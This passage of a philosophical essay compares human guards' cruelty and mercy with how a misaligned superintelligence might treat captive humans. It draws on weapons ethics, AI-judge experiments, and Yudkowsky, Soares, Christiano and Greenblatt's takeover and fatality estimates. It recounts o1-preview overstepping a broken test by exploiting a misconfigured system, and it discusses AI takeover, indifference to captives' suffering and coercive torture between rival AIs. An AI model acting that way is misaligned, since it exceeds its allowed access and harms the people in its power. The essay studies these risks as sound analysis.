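Heyns then asks whether machines should have the power of life and death. He would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they would save many lives, because he thinks they violate the rights to life and dignity. He would allow weapons with some autonomy if a human kept meaningful control over the use of force. In a passage that Heller quotes, he writes that a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision. Elsewhere he says that the most offensive part of being killed by a machine is losing the hope of mercy, since nobody is there to feel empathy or hear an appeal.

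Prisoners have a similar hope when they ask an officer for something he could refuse, but it is sometimes worth very little. The prisoners who hid the girl at Auschwitz could appeal to Muhsfeldt, who hesitated and then had her killed. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has asked whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aeroplane's commander might in principle be merciful. A small chance of mercy still matters to the person who receives it, but it has to be weighed against the people whom angry or frightened soldiers kill.

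### How often soldiers spare people

Heller thinks critics compare real machines with imaginary soldiers who see clearly, reason well, control their anger and can look their targets in the face. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see its targets' faces, and neither can someone firing a rocket from 50 miles away. Compassion also can't prevent a soldier from killing a civilian by mistake. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan alone.

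The laws of war already forbid soldiers to deliberately kill civilians or enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so mercy here means sparing an enemy whom a soldier may lawfully kill. Heller thinks this is rare, and cites figures from the Vietnam War in which about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. But a soldier who fired ten times and deliberately held back once would still be among the 90%. Nobody can count the people a soldier chose not to shoot unless he tells someone.

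Heller also doubts that this kind of mercy is always good. At Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They argued over whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. The philosopher Michael Walzer admires what the soldiers did. Heller replies that the German could have gone on to kill prisoners or murder Jews, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, even if it was defending its country from invasion.

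### Sparrow on respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks something could be wrong with autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer innocent people. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepts that they might distinguish targets well in places with few civilians, such as underwater, but he objects to judging them only by whether they do better than soldiers. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters is not excused by the fact that others typically kill three.

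His deeper objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and not just as part of a situation. A soldier who considers whether someone is a civilian recognises that the person may have a right not to be attacked. If a robot makes the choice, nobody seems to have recognised the person it kills.

Sparrow sees a difficulty with this. The robot may be only a tool, in which case the officer who sends it is the one who kills the target and can respect or disrespect them. An officer who launches a cruise missile doesn't usually know whom it will kill either. Heller similarly says that autonomous weapons carry out rules humans have given them and decide nothing themselves.

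Sparrow therefore relies instead on what people think the use of a robot expresses. He thinks that exposing people to being killed by a robot treats them "like vermin", and that widespread hostility to such weapons shows that many people agree. Mutilating a corpse is wrong for a similar reason, although the dead person feels nothing. He admits that the objection is weaker than some critics would like, because it depends partly on convention. If people got used to autonomous weapons, they might stop seeing their use as an insult.

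People in danger might prefer machines even if being handled by one is an insult. Some supporters of military robots argue that civilians in a war zone would choose robots over badly trained, heavily armed 19-year-olds. Sparrow replies that an army that offers civilians only those two choices has coerced their consent. His reply would also apply to a prison that offered only violent guards or machines. A prisoner's choice of the machines would still be some evidence that he expected them to hurt him less, though it would not mean that he had agreed to his imprisonment or excused the state from providing decent guards.

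### Sympathy in human and machine judges

The weapons debate has little direct evidence about what mercy depends on, but experiments with judges provide some. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the more or the less sympathetic of two defendants had brought the appeal. The defendants' personal characteristics were legally irrelevant.

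The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics, so a reader could not have discovered from them that sympathy had played a part. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that the same researchers later gave the case to 91 law students and got the opposite result.

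Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. The model followed precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. They tried various instructions but could not make it behave more like the human judges. GPT-4o followed the law in more than 90% of cases, compared with 85% for the students, according to Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*.

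The human half of the comparison is less secure. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions:

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 federal judges | War crimes | None detected | Large |
| 91 law students | War crimes | Strong | Little or none |
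| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strong | None found |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None found |

A car accident may simply arouse less feeling than a war crime, or the first result may have owed something to its small sample.

A newer model, GPT-5, has since been tested on the car-accident case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that AI models had applied the legal rules in such a case consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong. This supports the finding that models follow legal rules closely, but it provides little evidence about mercy, because sympathy had not moved the human judges in that case either. No one seems to have published a repeat of the war-crimes experiment with a newer model.

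Posner doesn't think strict obedience to the law is clearly better. Law students had behaved much like the machine, so he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Sympathy can correct a harsh rule, but in the war-crimes experiment it also left the less sympathetic defendant worse off, while GPT-4o gave neither man an advantage.

These results also depend on the model's instructions. In tests, models from three companies largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide by what was just. Asking them to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than humans. A prison officer often has more room for sympathy than a judge deciding an appeal, because the rules may allow him to overlook an offence. A model that ignores a defendant's character when the law makes it irrelevant might still consider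 a prisoner's bereavement if its instructions allowed it to.

### From the battlefield to the prison

A weapon may engage its target for only a few seconds, while a custodian oversees the same captives for years. Mercy in war is usually a single decision not to fire, but in prison it more often consists of many small acts, such as fetching water or noticing that someone has stopped talking. Arkin's argument concerns violence, but people in custody can also die of neglect. A robot without anger would not beat a prisoner for insolence, but it would check on him at night only if its design led it to.

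Several of Heller's arguments against relying on compassion are weaker in a prison. Guards work close to the people they guard, and most prisoners are in much the same position as an enemy who has already surrendered. The German at Anzio might have returned to fight, but a pillow does not make a prisoner more dangerous. Some favours put others at risk, such as smuggling in a phone for a drug dealer, but most of the kindnesses described earlier did not.

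Strict obedience to rules would also have different effects in war and in prison. The laws of war mainly restrain the person holding the weapon, so a machine that never broke them would protect civilians. Many prison rules restrain the prisoner, and the guards in Poole and Regoli's study left most breaches unreported. A machine that applied prison rules as strictly as GPT-4o applied precedent could be much harsher than those guards. But it would also obey the rules that protect prisoners, including limits on force, unless somebody changed its instructions.

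Arkin's argument about fear applies better to prisons. A guard may use pepper spray because he is afraid of what will happen if he waits, while a machine that nobody minded losing could wait to see whether the prisoner calmed down. But Heller thinks the best objection to autonomous weapons is that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers die. If machines made custody cheaper and staff safer, governments might likewise imprison more people, even if each prisoner suffered less violence.

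Everyone in the weapons debate also assumes that humans give the machines their purposes. Carpenter fears a commander who orders torture, while Heller expects humans to choose lawful rules and answer for how they use the weapons. If a superintelligence had taken control for itself, it would have no commander who could give a cruel order or be told by a court to withdraw one.

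## Which abuses and mercies would remain under a superintelligent custodian

Suppose a superintelligence has taken control, shares no norms with humans, and keeps them alive in its custody. We cannot test how it would treat them, but each behaviour of human staff depends on some trait or circumstance, and we can ask whether the same trait or circumstance would apply to this custodian. The answers are only as reliable as the assumption that it shares no norms with humans, which is open to doubt.

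The abuses and mercies that remain would depend largely on why the custodian keeps people alive. It might keep them for their labour, for information about how they behave, or as a reserve in case they prove useful later. Its goal might also refer to humans in a way nobody intended, such as keeping as many human hearts beating as possible. A custodian that wants labour has a reason to keep people fit and alert. If its goal is to keep hearts beating, it might keep everyone unconscious in bed to reduce accidents.

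### Force without anger

A machine that shares no norms with humans could still have something like anger, but guards' violence also depends on circumstances that a superintelligence would not face. A guard who beats a prisoner for insolence cares what the prisoner and other guards think of him. A single superintelligence has no colleagues, and it doesn't need a prisoner's respect to control him. It has little to fear, because it can send a robot into a dangerous cell and lose only the robot. It also has no sexual desire. The guards at Marcy beat Robert Brooks while he was handcuffed, and a custodian that only wanted him to stay still would have had no reason to beat him.

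A superintelligent custodian would still use force when it served a goal. It might drag people out of a building in order to use it, sedate them, or hurt one person to deter the rest. It might punish less often than human staff because it could prevent more offences. Officers punish a man for carrying a knife partly because they can't watch him all day, while a machine that could watch everyone would take the knife away before he used it.

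A superintelligent custodian could pursue its goals with full effort without feeling anger. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, points out that the chess program Stockfish 16 plays to win every pawn without anything like human passion. It does so because a general search for winning moves leads to that kind of play. A version that let its opponent keep a pawn or two once its win was certain would be no simpler to build.

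Yudkowsky also describes a test in which o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden text. A fault in the test kept the target computer from starting. The model scanned the network, found another part of the system that was misconfigured, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the text. Neither program was hurting anyone, so the examples show only that a machine can be persistent without emotion. A superintelligence might be just as persistent with a captive who stood in the way of its goal.

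A custodian that wants only results may even choose a more painful method than an angry guard would. Imagine that it can clear a building in two ways. The careful way costs it 10 units of energy and hurts nobody, while the rough way costs 9 but causes 1,000 units of suffering. If it gives each unit of suffering a weight of *w*, it will choose the careful way only if

9 + 1,000*w* > 10,

which means that *w* must be more than 0.001. If *w* is zero, it will hurt everyone in the building to save one unit of energy. The numbers are invented, but they show that indifference can do great harm without malice, and that a very small amount of concern could sometimes prevent it.

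From the 1950s to the 1970s, the dermatologist Albert Kligman tested chemicals on prisoners at Holmesburg prison in Philadelphia. He later recalled seeing "acres of skin" on his first visit. He paid the men and didn't need to hate them to experiment on them. A superintelligence that wanted to know how people respond to a drug or to isolation would have a similar reason to experiment on its captives, and no court or newspaper could make it stop. It might need fewer subjects than a human scientist, since it could predict many results and learn more from each test. It would lose this reason to hurt people once it had learned what it wanted.

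According to Rivera, the fear and irregularity of prison violence seem to do the most psychological harm. People might therefore find it easier to live with a custodian that used force only for settled reasons than with a moody guard, but only if they understood those reasons. If the custodian moved families between buildings on a schedule too complicated for them to follow, the moves would seem random to them despite being perfectly regular.

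### Needs that serve no goal

Most causes of neglect would disappear. A superintelligence with enough machines could look into every cell at once, all night, without getting tired or used to what it saw. It could check a man's heart instead of guessing whether he was lying about chest pain. It would have nobody else to leave the problem to. The man who died of dehydration at Calhoun State Prison would have had water, if the custodian's goal required him to be alive.

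This may be weak protection, because a goal of keeping humans alive need not require any particular human to live. Suppose the custodian wants 10,000 people and can raise a new one using 100 units of resources. It then has no reason to use 150 units to cure someone who falls ill. Human hospitals also refuse some treatments because they cost too much, but they don't count a newborn baby as a replacement for the patient.

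In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers a superintelligence that enslaves people for what they produce. He argues that a patient one would provide food, health care and education if these increased the total value it could extract in the long run, and that its self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. By the same reasoning, it would treat an infection that kept a man from working, but it would spend nothing on relieving the pain of a woman too old to work, or on letting two brothers live near each other, unless doing so raised somebody's output.

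A superintelligent custodian would need some reason to meet these needs, even if doing so took almost none of its resources. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about whether superintelligences would leave Earth its sunlight. Earth takes up about 0.000000045% of the sky as seen from the sun, and the same share of the $170 billion fortune he attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault would be about $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. A custodian that likewise left a prisoner without a pillow would be indifferent rather than neglectful, because it recognises no duty to provide one.

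Some human cruelty and mercy would continue among captives in AI custody, even with no human staff. Captives could meet some of the needs that the custodian ignored by sharing food and sitting with the dying, unless it kept them apart. They could also hurt one another, as the gangs did in Georgia's understaffed prisons. A custodian interested only in the number of people alive might prevent murders but allow extortion.

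### An end to bribery

A guard who takes bribes wants things his employer doesn't want him to have, but a superintelligence that rules for its own purposes has no employer. If it released someone in exchange for something it wanted, that would be a trade, not the misuse of a post. Captives could not blackmail it either, because it has no manager for them to tell. The smuggling described earlier would end because no staff would go home every evening and come back with phones and drugs.

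People like Oskar Schindler's workers would lose the protection that bribery can buy. Schindler could bribe Amon Göth because Göth's greed sometimes conflicted with the aims of the SS. A superintelligence that cared only about its goal would have no similar weakness. Even if it wanted diamonds, the captives would own only what it let them keep. They could not leave valuables with a neighbour for later, as some Jews from Wierzbnik did, and nobody outside would be free to pay on their behalf.

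### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume considered a relationship this unequal in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought that rules of justice, such as respect for property, exist because they are useful to society, and that people may ignore them when they stop being useful, as after a shipwreck or in a city dying of hunger. He then imagined creatures living among us that could reason but were so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us suffer for their resentment, however badly we provoked them.

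Hume thought rules of justice wouldn't bind us in dealing with such creatures, because we would gain nothing by following them. The creatures would have to give up anything we wanted: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". But he thought the "laws of humanity" would still oblige us to treat them gently, and that only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them.

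Real prisoners can riot, go on strike or complain to a judge, but humans in the custody of a superintelligence might be as helpless as the weaker creatures Hume described. Hume wrote from the stronger party's point of view and assumed it could feel compassion. If it can't, his argument leaves the weaker creatures protected only when that suits the custodian.

Even the capacity for compassion may not be enough. Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves this far above American Indians and had abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them.

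Many philosophers reject Hume's account of justice. Followers of Immanuel Kant, for example, hold that rational beings owe one another respect however unequal their strength. If they are right, the captives would have a valid complaint against the custodian. But a complaint can change someone's conduct only if they accept the standard behind it or fear somebody who does, and this custodian would do neither.

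A superintelligence could pick out one person among millions, know better than any nurse what would help, and act without anyone's permission. The only thing it would lack for mercy is a reason to act for that person's sake. It would also be free of the favouritism that comes with sympathy. It would not give a prisoner an extra visit because it identified with him, and it would not report black prisoners more often than white ones unless doing so served its purposes.

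A custodian that did not care about prisoners might still speak gently to a frightened man to keep him from breaking things or injuring himself. He would feel better, which is worth something even if the machine felt nothing. But imitated kindness lasts only while it is useful. Christo Brand cared about Mandela and so, by his account, warned him about the hidden microphone. A custodian that only pretended to care would have had no reason to warn him, and it might replace gentle talk with sedatives once they became cheaper.

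### What people could still offer

Bargaining doesn't require sympathy, so it could survive if captives had something the custodian wanted. In the earlier example of the guard and the prisoner, the guard made concessions because he had more to lose from a fight than the prisoner did. As coercion comes to require almost no effort or risk, the captive makes the concessions instead.

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks that even very weak creatures can have a lot to offer. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, in response to people who say a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. We can't force them to do this work, since all we can do is kill them. In her view, we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them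 what we want.

A superintelligence could talk to us, so even people with no skills could sometimes save it trouble by getting out of its way. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, since ants can do many things we can't.

Thompson points out that humans might still have useful work even if AI were better at everything, because AI could spend its time on more valuable tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania, which is slower at making both, needs 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, and they trade, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

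Yudkowsky objects that this calculation assumes that both populations exist. If a person uses 5 units of resources a day and does work worth 3, an AI that cared only about output would do better to take the resources for itself. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* makes the point more generally. At first glance, a powerful creature will take people's property if it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of anything they would produce with it.

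An AI custodian would already have some reason to feed people, so it could make use of even those who work poorly. But it would not have to give them anything beyond their keep unless better treatment made them work better.

If people do produce something valuable, a patient custodian has a reason not to take everything at once. Thompson compares two policies. The custodian can steal everything now, gaining *S*, and then get only *s* in each later period because people have lost the means or the will to produce. Or it can tax them, gaining *T* in every period. If a gain in the next period is worth *δ* times as much to it as the same gain now, taxing is at least as good when

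*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, *δ* must be at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. His model explains why it might leave people enough to keep producing, but they would still get nothing in return for the tax.

Thompson also thinks people could make a superintelligence pay in advance by producing only enough for themselves until it did. This resembles a prison strike, but the people in his model can live on what they produce, while captives depend on the custodian for food. The custodian could stop feeding the strikers or use machines to do their work. If it needed them alive, they could refuse to eat. But the US military fed hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay through tubes in their noses, and a superintelligence could probably do the same more easily.

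Information and willing cooperation are harder to take by force. A custodian that wanted to know how people make friends would learn little by watching people it had terrified, so it might offer them comfort or some freedom to get more natural behaviour. A person could also keep a memory to himself and trade it for a favour, at least until the custodian learned to read brains or predict what he would say. Such trades would mostly benefit people with something interesting to tell.

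### One agent makes and applies the rules

When Brand put the baby in Mandela's arms, he broke a rule that other people had made. Rule-bending is possible only when those who apply the rules didn't make them. A superintelligence that both makes and applies the rules can't bend one in a captive's favour, because letting someone off would be making an exception to its own rule.

A superintelligent custodian would have more discretion than any prison officer, and captives could no longer appeal to one official against another. Prisoners in Texas got a federal judge to overrule the state, and a prisoner with a harsh officer can wait for a kinder one to come on duty. But divided authority also lets staff break rules that protect prisoners. New York had a directive requiring officers to stop colleagues from using excessive force, yet guards at Marcy watched colleagues beat a prisoner. If a superintelligence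 decided to limit force, no subordinate would ignore the limit.

Thompson notes that rulers sometimes limit their own powers so that their subjects will invest and produce more. A superintelligent custodian might, for the same reason, promise to take no more than a certain share, or to follow a set procedure before taking anything. The people it held could rely on the promise only as long as keeping it benefited the custodian.

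The gap could reopen if the superintelligence had to delegate. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that an AI whose goal was to make paperclips might not seize all resources, because it might be unable to control the other AIs it used to acquire them. A subordinate AI with slightly different aims might overlook something its superior wanted punished. But it would do so for its own purposes, so the captives would benefit only by luck. Thompson assumes a superintelligence strong enough to control its subordinates.

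### The behaviours compared

For a single custodian with one goal and no human feelings, the comparison comes out like this:

| Behaviour of human staff | What it depends on | Under a superintelligent custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Violence from anger, fear or concern for status | Emotions and the opinions of colleagues and prisoners | Disappears |
| Sexual abuse | Desire, or enjoyment of power over someone | Disappears, unless it somehow serves the goal |
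| Force used to get a result | A goal that a captive obstructs | Survives, and may be more painful if that is cheaper |
| Harmful experiments | Something to learn from captives | Survive until the custodian has learned it |
| Neglect from fatigue, disbelief or short staffing | Limited attention, knowledge and labour | Disappears |
| Failure to meet needs for other reasons | Lack of concern for the captive | Changes into lasting indifference to needs outside the goal |
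| Corruption | Private wants that conflict with an employer's | Disappears, and so does the chance of buying one's life |
| Sympathy and mercy | Caring about a captive for his own sake | Disappear, though useful imitations may remain |
| Bargaining | Something captives can give or withhold, and costly coercion | Shrinks, perhaps to information and cooperation |
| Rule-bending | A gap between rule-maker and enforcer | Disappears, along with illicit breaches of protective rules |

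### One lenient officer in five

Human staff also differ from one another, and captives can take advantage of the differences. As Creel and Hellman note in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), one automated system can replace thousands of people who each decided by their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary.

Suppose that one officer in five would let a prisoner make a forbidden phone call to his sick daughter, and that he meets three officers on each shift. If each meeting is an independent draw from a large staff, the chance that at least one of the three is lenient is

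1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

or about 49%. Over ten shifts he meets 30 officers, and the chance is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 99.9%. In a real prison he would keep meeting some of the same officers, which lowers the figure, but he would also learn whom to ask.

Suppose every custodian is a copy of one system, which has a 20% chance of being lenient. A prisoner's chance of having got the call is 20% by the end of the first shift and still 20% after ten years, because every copy gives him the same answer. On average, a fifth of the custodians are lenient, as with human officers. But with human officers nearly every prisoner eventually finds someone to help him, while with copies either all the prisoners get help or none do.

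The same arithmetic applies to brutality. If one officer in five would beat him, a prisoner has a 49% chance of meeting such an officer during his first shift in custody and is almost certain to meet one within ten shifts. If the custodians are all copies of one another, there is an 80% chance that he never will. Variety among staff helps a prisoner when he needs only one person to say yes, but it also exposes him to the one violent person who can do lasting damage. Uniform custodians would all be merciful, all be violent, or all be neither.

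Variety can also fail to increase the total amount of help. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If three people apply for two jobs, one will go without whether the firms rank applicants with the same algorithm or with different ones. But if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people get jobs when the algorithms differ, because an applicant who fails one test may pass another. A prison with ten pillows for twelve men is like the first case, since a kinder officer can only change who goes without. Ignoring a forbidden phone call is more like the second, because letting one man make a call doesn't take away another man's chance.

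Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm need not always give the same answer. A superintelligence could grant one request in five at random, and a persistent captive would then do as well as he would with human officers. It would need a reason to do this, perhaps that people who sometimes get what they want are easier to manage.

### Several rival superintelligences

If several superintelligences competed for power, captives might regain some of this variety, along with a chance to bargain. In Thompson's model, the most detailed version of this idea, each AI controls its own territory and can take whatever it likes from the people there, but they can move to a rival's territory. An AI that takes too much loses its producers, so a patient one will take less. The condition for taking less is the same as for taxing, except that the AI's later income falls because people have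 left.

People in custody can't leave, however, and Thompson accepts that the protection fails in that case or when the AIs collude. Rival AIs might instead buy captives from one another, as slave owners did. Competition would then raise the price of a productive worker, but the AI that sold him would get the money.

Variety among AIs would be of little use for the same reason. If five AIs each had an independent 20% chance of being lenient, the chance that at least one was lenient would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But a captive of one AI would still have only a 20% chance of leniency, because he couldn't wait for another to come on duty as he could on a prison wing.

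The AIs might also tend to reach the same verdicts. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether decision systems that share training data tend to produce bad outcomes for the same people, and found that they reliably did. The results were more mixed for systems that adapted the same underlying model in different ways. These were ordinary machine-learning systems, and superintelligences might diverge much further from their common origins. If all five AIs gave the same verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance that at least one was lenient would fall from 67% to about 44%.

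Law might help captives who could neither move nor bargain. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree doesn't need locals to want his skills or share his values, as long as they obey laws that protect his property. Hanson thinks that if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with us, humans could live comfortably on a small part of a very rich economy. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, likewise expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete.

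The AIs would need some reason to include humans in such a law. The blogger Guive suggests in *The case for AI property rights* that each AI would fear becoming the next victim if seizing property became normal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without making his neighbours worry that he will rob them. The AIs might also inspect each other's minds to check that a promise was honest, which humans could not do.

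How well the comparison with hens fits depends on whom the AIs would protect. A weaker AI might fear that the strongest would treat it the way all the AIs had treated humans, and so want a law that also protected the weak. But whom humans protect has changed over time, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that until fairly recently people often did not respect the property of other human cultures. Captives who had already lost their property and freedom would also need the AIs to give something back, which is more than Hanson's retirees ask for.

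Divisions among rulers can still give their subjects opportunities. Hume observed that men, when united, were strong enough to keep women in slavery, but women could usually break up the alliance and win a share of men's rights. He credited women's charm and skill in dealing with men, so his example depends on rulers who want their subjects' affection. Rival AIs might instead want human information or labour, or help in sabotaging one another.

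Rivalry between AIs could also bring back dangers that a single custodian would remove. If one AI valued its captives, another could threaten to hurt them to gain an advantage over it. An AI might torture people, even people it felt no anger towards, to show its rivals that it carries out its threats.

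## Whether such a custodian would really share no human norms

A superintelligence that had read most of what people have written would know their norms very well. It could predict which punishments a jury would call cruel, or what a good nurse would say to a dying man. But to share a norm, it would also have to treat the norm as a reason to act. A con man knows what people expect of a friend and uses that knowledge to rob them, whereas an officer who shares the norm against leaving a man thirsty treats it as a reason to bring him water. Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would treat any human norm as a reason. It is also unclear whether its captives would be better off if it did.

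### Intelligence without kindness

Writers who accept the premise usually start from the idea that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that care deeply about how many stones are in a nest. Such creatures could be brilliant physicists and still have no interest in human happiness, because learning how the world works doesn't determine what they want.

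In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some humans like having them around. He thinks an AI that liked having humans around would be safe if it liked them more than anything else it could make from the same material, but that nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

Getting the AI's values partly right may not be enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge along with their desire for love, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might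 count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and doubt that an AI would get even this close to caring about people.

Several of the examples are forms of custody. In one, the AI separates people so that they can't kill each other. This would put all of humanity in solitary confinement to protect people from one another, as prisons sometimes do with a prisoner whom others have threatened.

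They also think an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who love nature might still want to get rid of mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans but also liked order might alter them so that they never complained.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, argued against this view in an exchange with Soares. He pointed out that humans, the one highly intelligent species we know, care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks they would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting those creatures. He claims only that an AI might be kind when kindness requires almost none of its resources, and he still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

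Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to peculiarities of human history, such as the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict others' behaviour, and religion. He argues that an AI with a different history would lack these causes. Christiano replies that if so many separate things lead to kindness, kindness can't be very unusual, and other histories will probably contain their own causes of it. For instance, developers train AI systems to imitate people and reward the systems for seeming kind.

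A simple calculation shows why the number of routes matters. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 separate preferences, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being concern for weaker creatures. The chance that at least one of them is such a concern is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With only ten preferences, it would be about 1%. But the numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the preferences arise independently and don't distort one another, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

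Soares and Christiano also disagree about what it means to help someone. Christiano thinks a person whose help a creature hates will ordinarily try something else. Soares worries that the creature might agree to each step and still reach an outcome it would never have chosen. The officer who began by sharing his lunch and ended by smuggling a phone also agreed to each step. Still, the exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

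The way humans treat animals is less reassuring for captives than for wild animals. Slight kindness protects a weak creature mainly from those who would gain very little by hurting it. People who pay for nature reserves also keep billions of chickens in crowded sheds, because they want cheap meat more than they want the chickens to be comfortable.

The argument against his view that Christiano finds most persuasive is that humans became kind before they became very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness made the AI do worse in training, the training would eventually remove that kindness. Christiano isn't convinced that kindness would usually have this effect on performance.

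### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Averaging over the possible outcomes, he expects about half of the people alive to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counts it as death if an AI turns someone into an extremely different person without their consent. He warns that the topic is very speculative and that he wrote the notes quickly.

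Greenblatt thinks that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of its industry. It might boil the oceans, for example. But keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a tiny motive to spare them might be enough.

He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a tiny motive to save people at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that an AI with this motive still wouldn't save them, because it was impatient, was racing against other AIs, or never acted on such a small priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that it would save people (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for AIs with stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

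He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and about 5% for killing during the takeover, bringing the total to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points, for a total of about half.

Many of the survivors could be captives. Greenblatt says that a slight motive might lead an AI to keep people in a shelter while it destroyed the natural world outside. His numbers cover whether people would live, and provide little information about how the AI would treat them.

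The fact that they were alive would also tell these captives something about their custodian. Suppose an AI is equally likely to care slightly about people or not at all. Suppose too that people survive under 80% of the AIs that care and 20% of those that don't, perhaps because the latter want their labour. Then among all the AIs that keep people alive, the share that care is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

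Given these invented numbers, people in AI custody would have reason to doubt that their custodian was wholly indifferent to them. But they could not conclude that it would treat them well, because it might care about them in one of the strange ways that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### Whether slight caring buys a slight share

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI could care slightly about people and still give them nothing, because even a billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, and the AI might have a better use for it. The reader compared this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person spends all his fruit money on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

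The disagreement is partly about the form of the AI's preferences. Suppose it divides its resources between its main project, which gets *x*, and people, who get *y*. If it values the result at

5*x* + 0.05*y*,

it will give people nothing however rich it is, because every unit is worth 100 times as much to it in the main project. But if it values the result at

0.99 log *x* + 0.01 log *y*,

it will give people exactly 1%, because each extra unit in the main project adds less than the one before. Someone might loosely describe both AIs as caring about people 1% as much as about the project.

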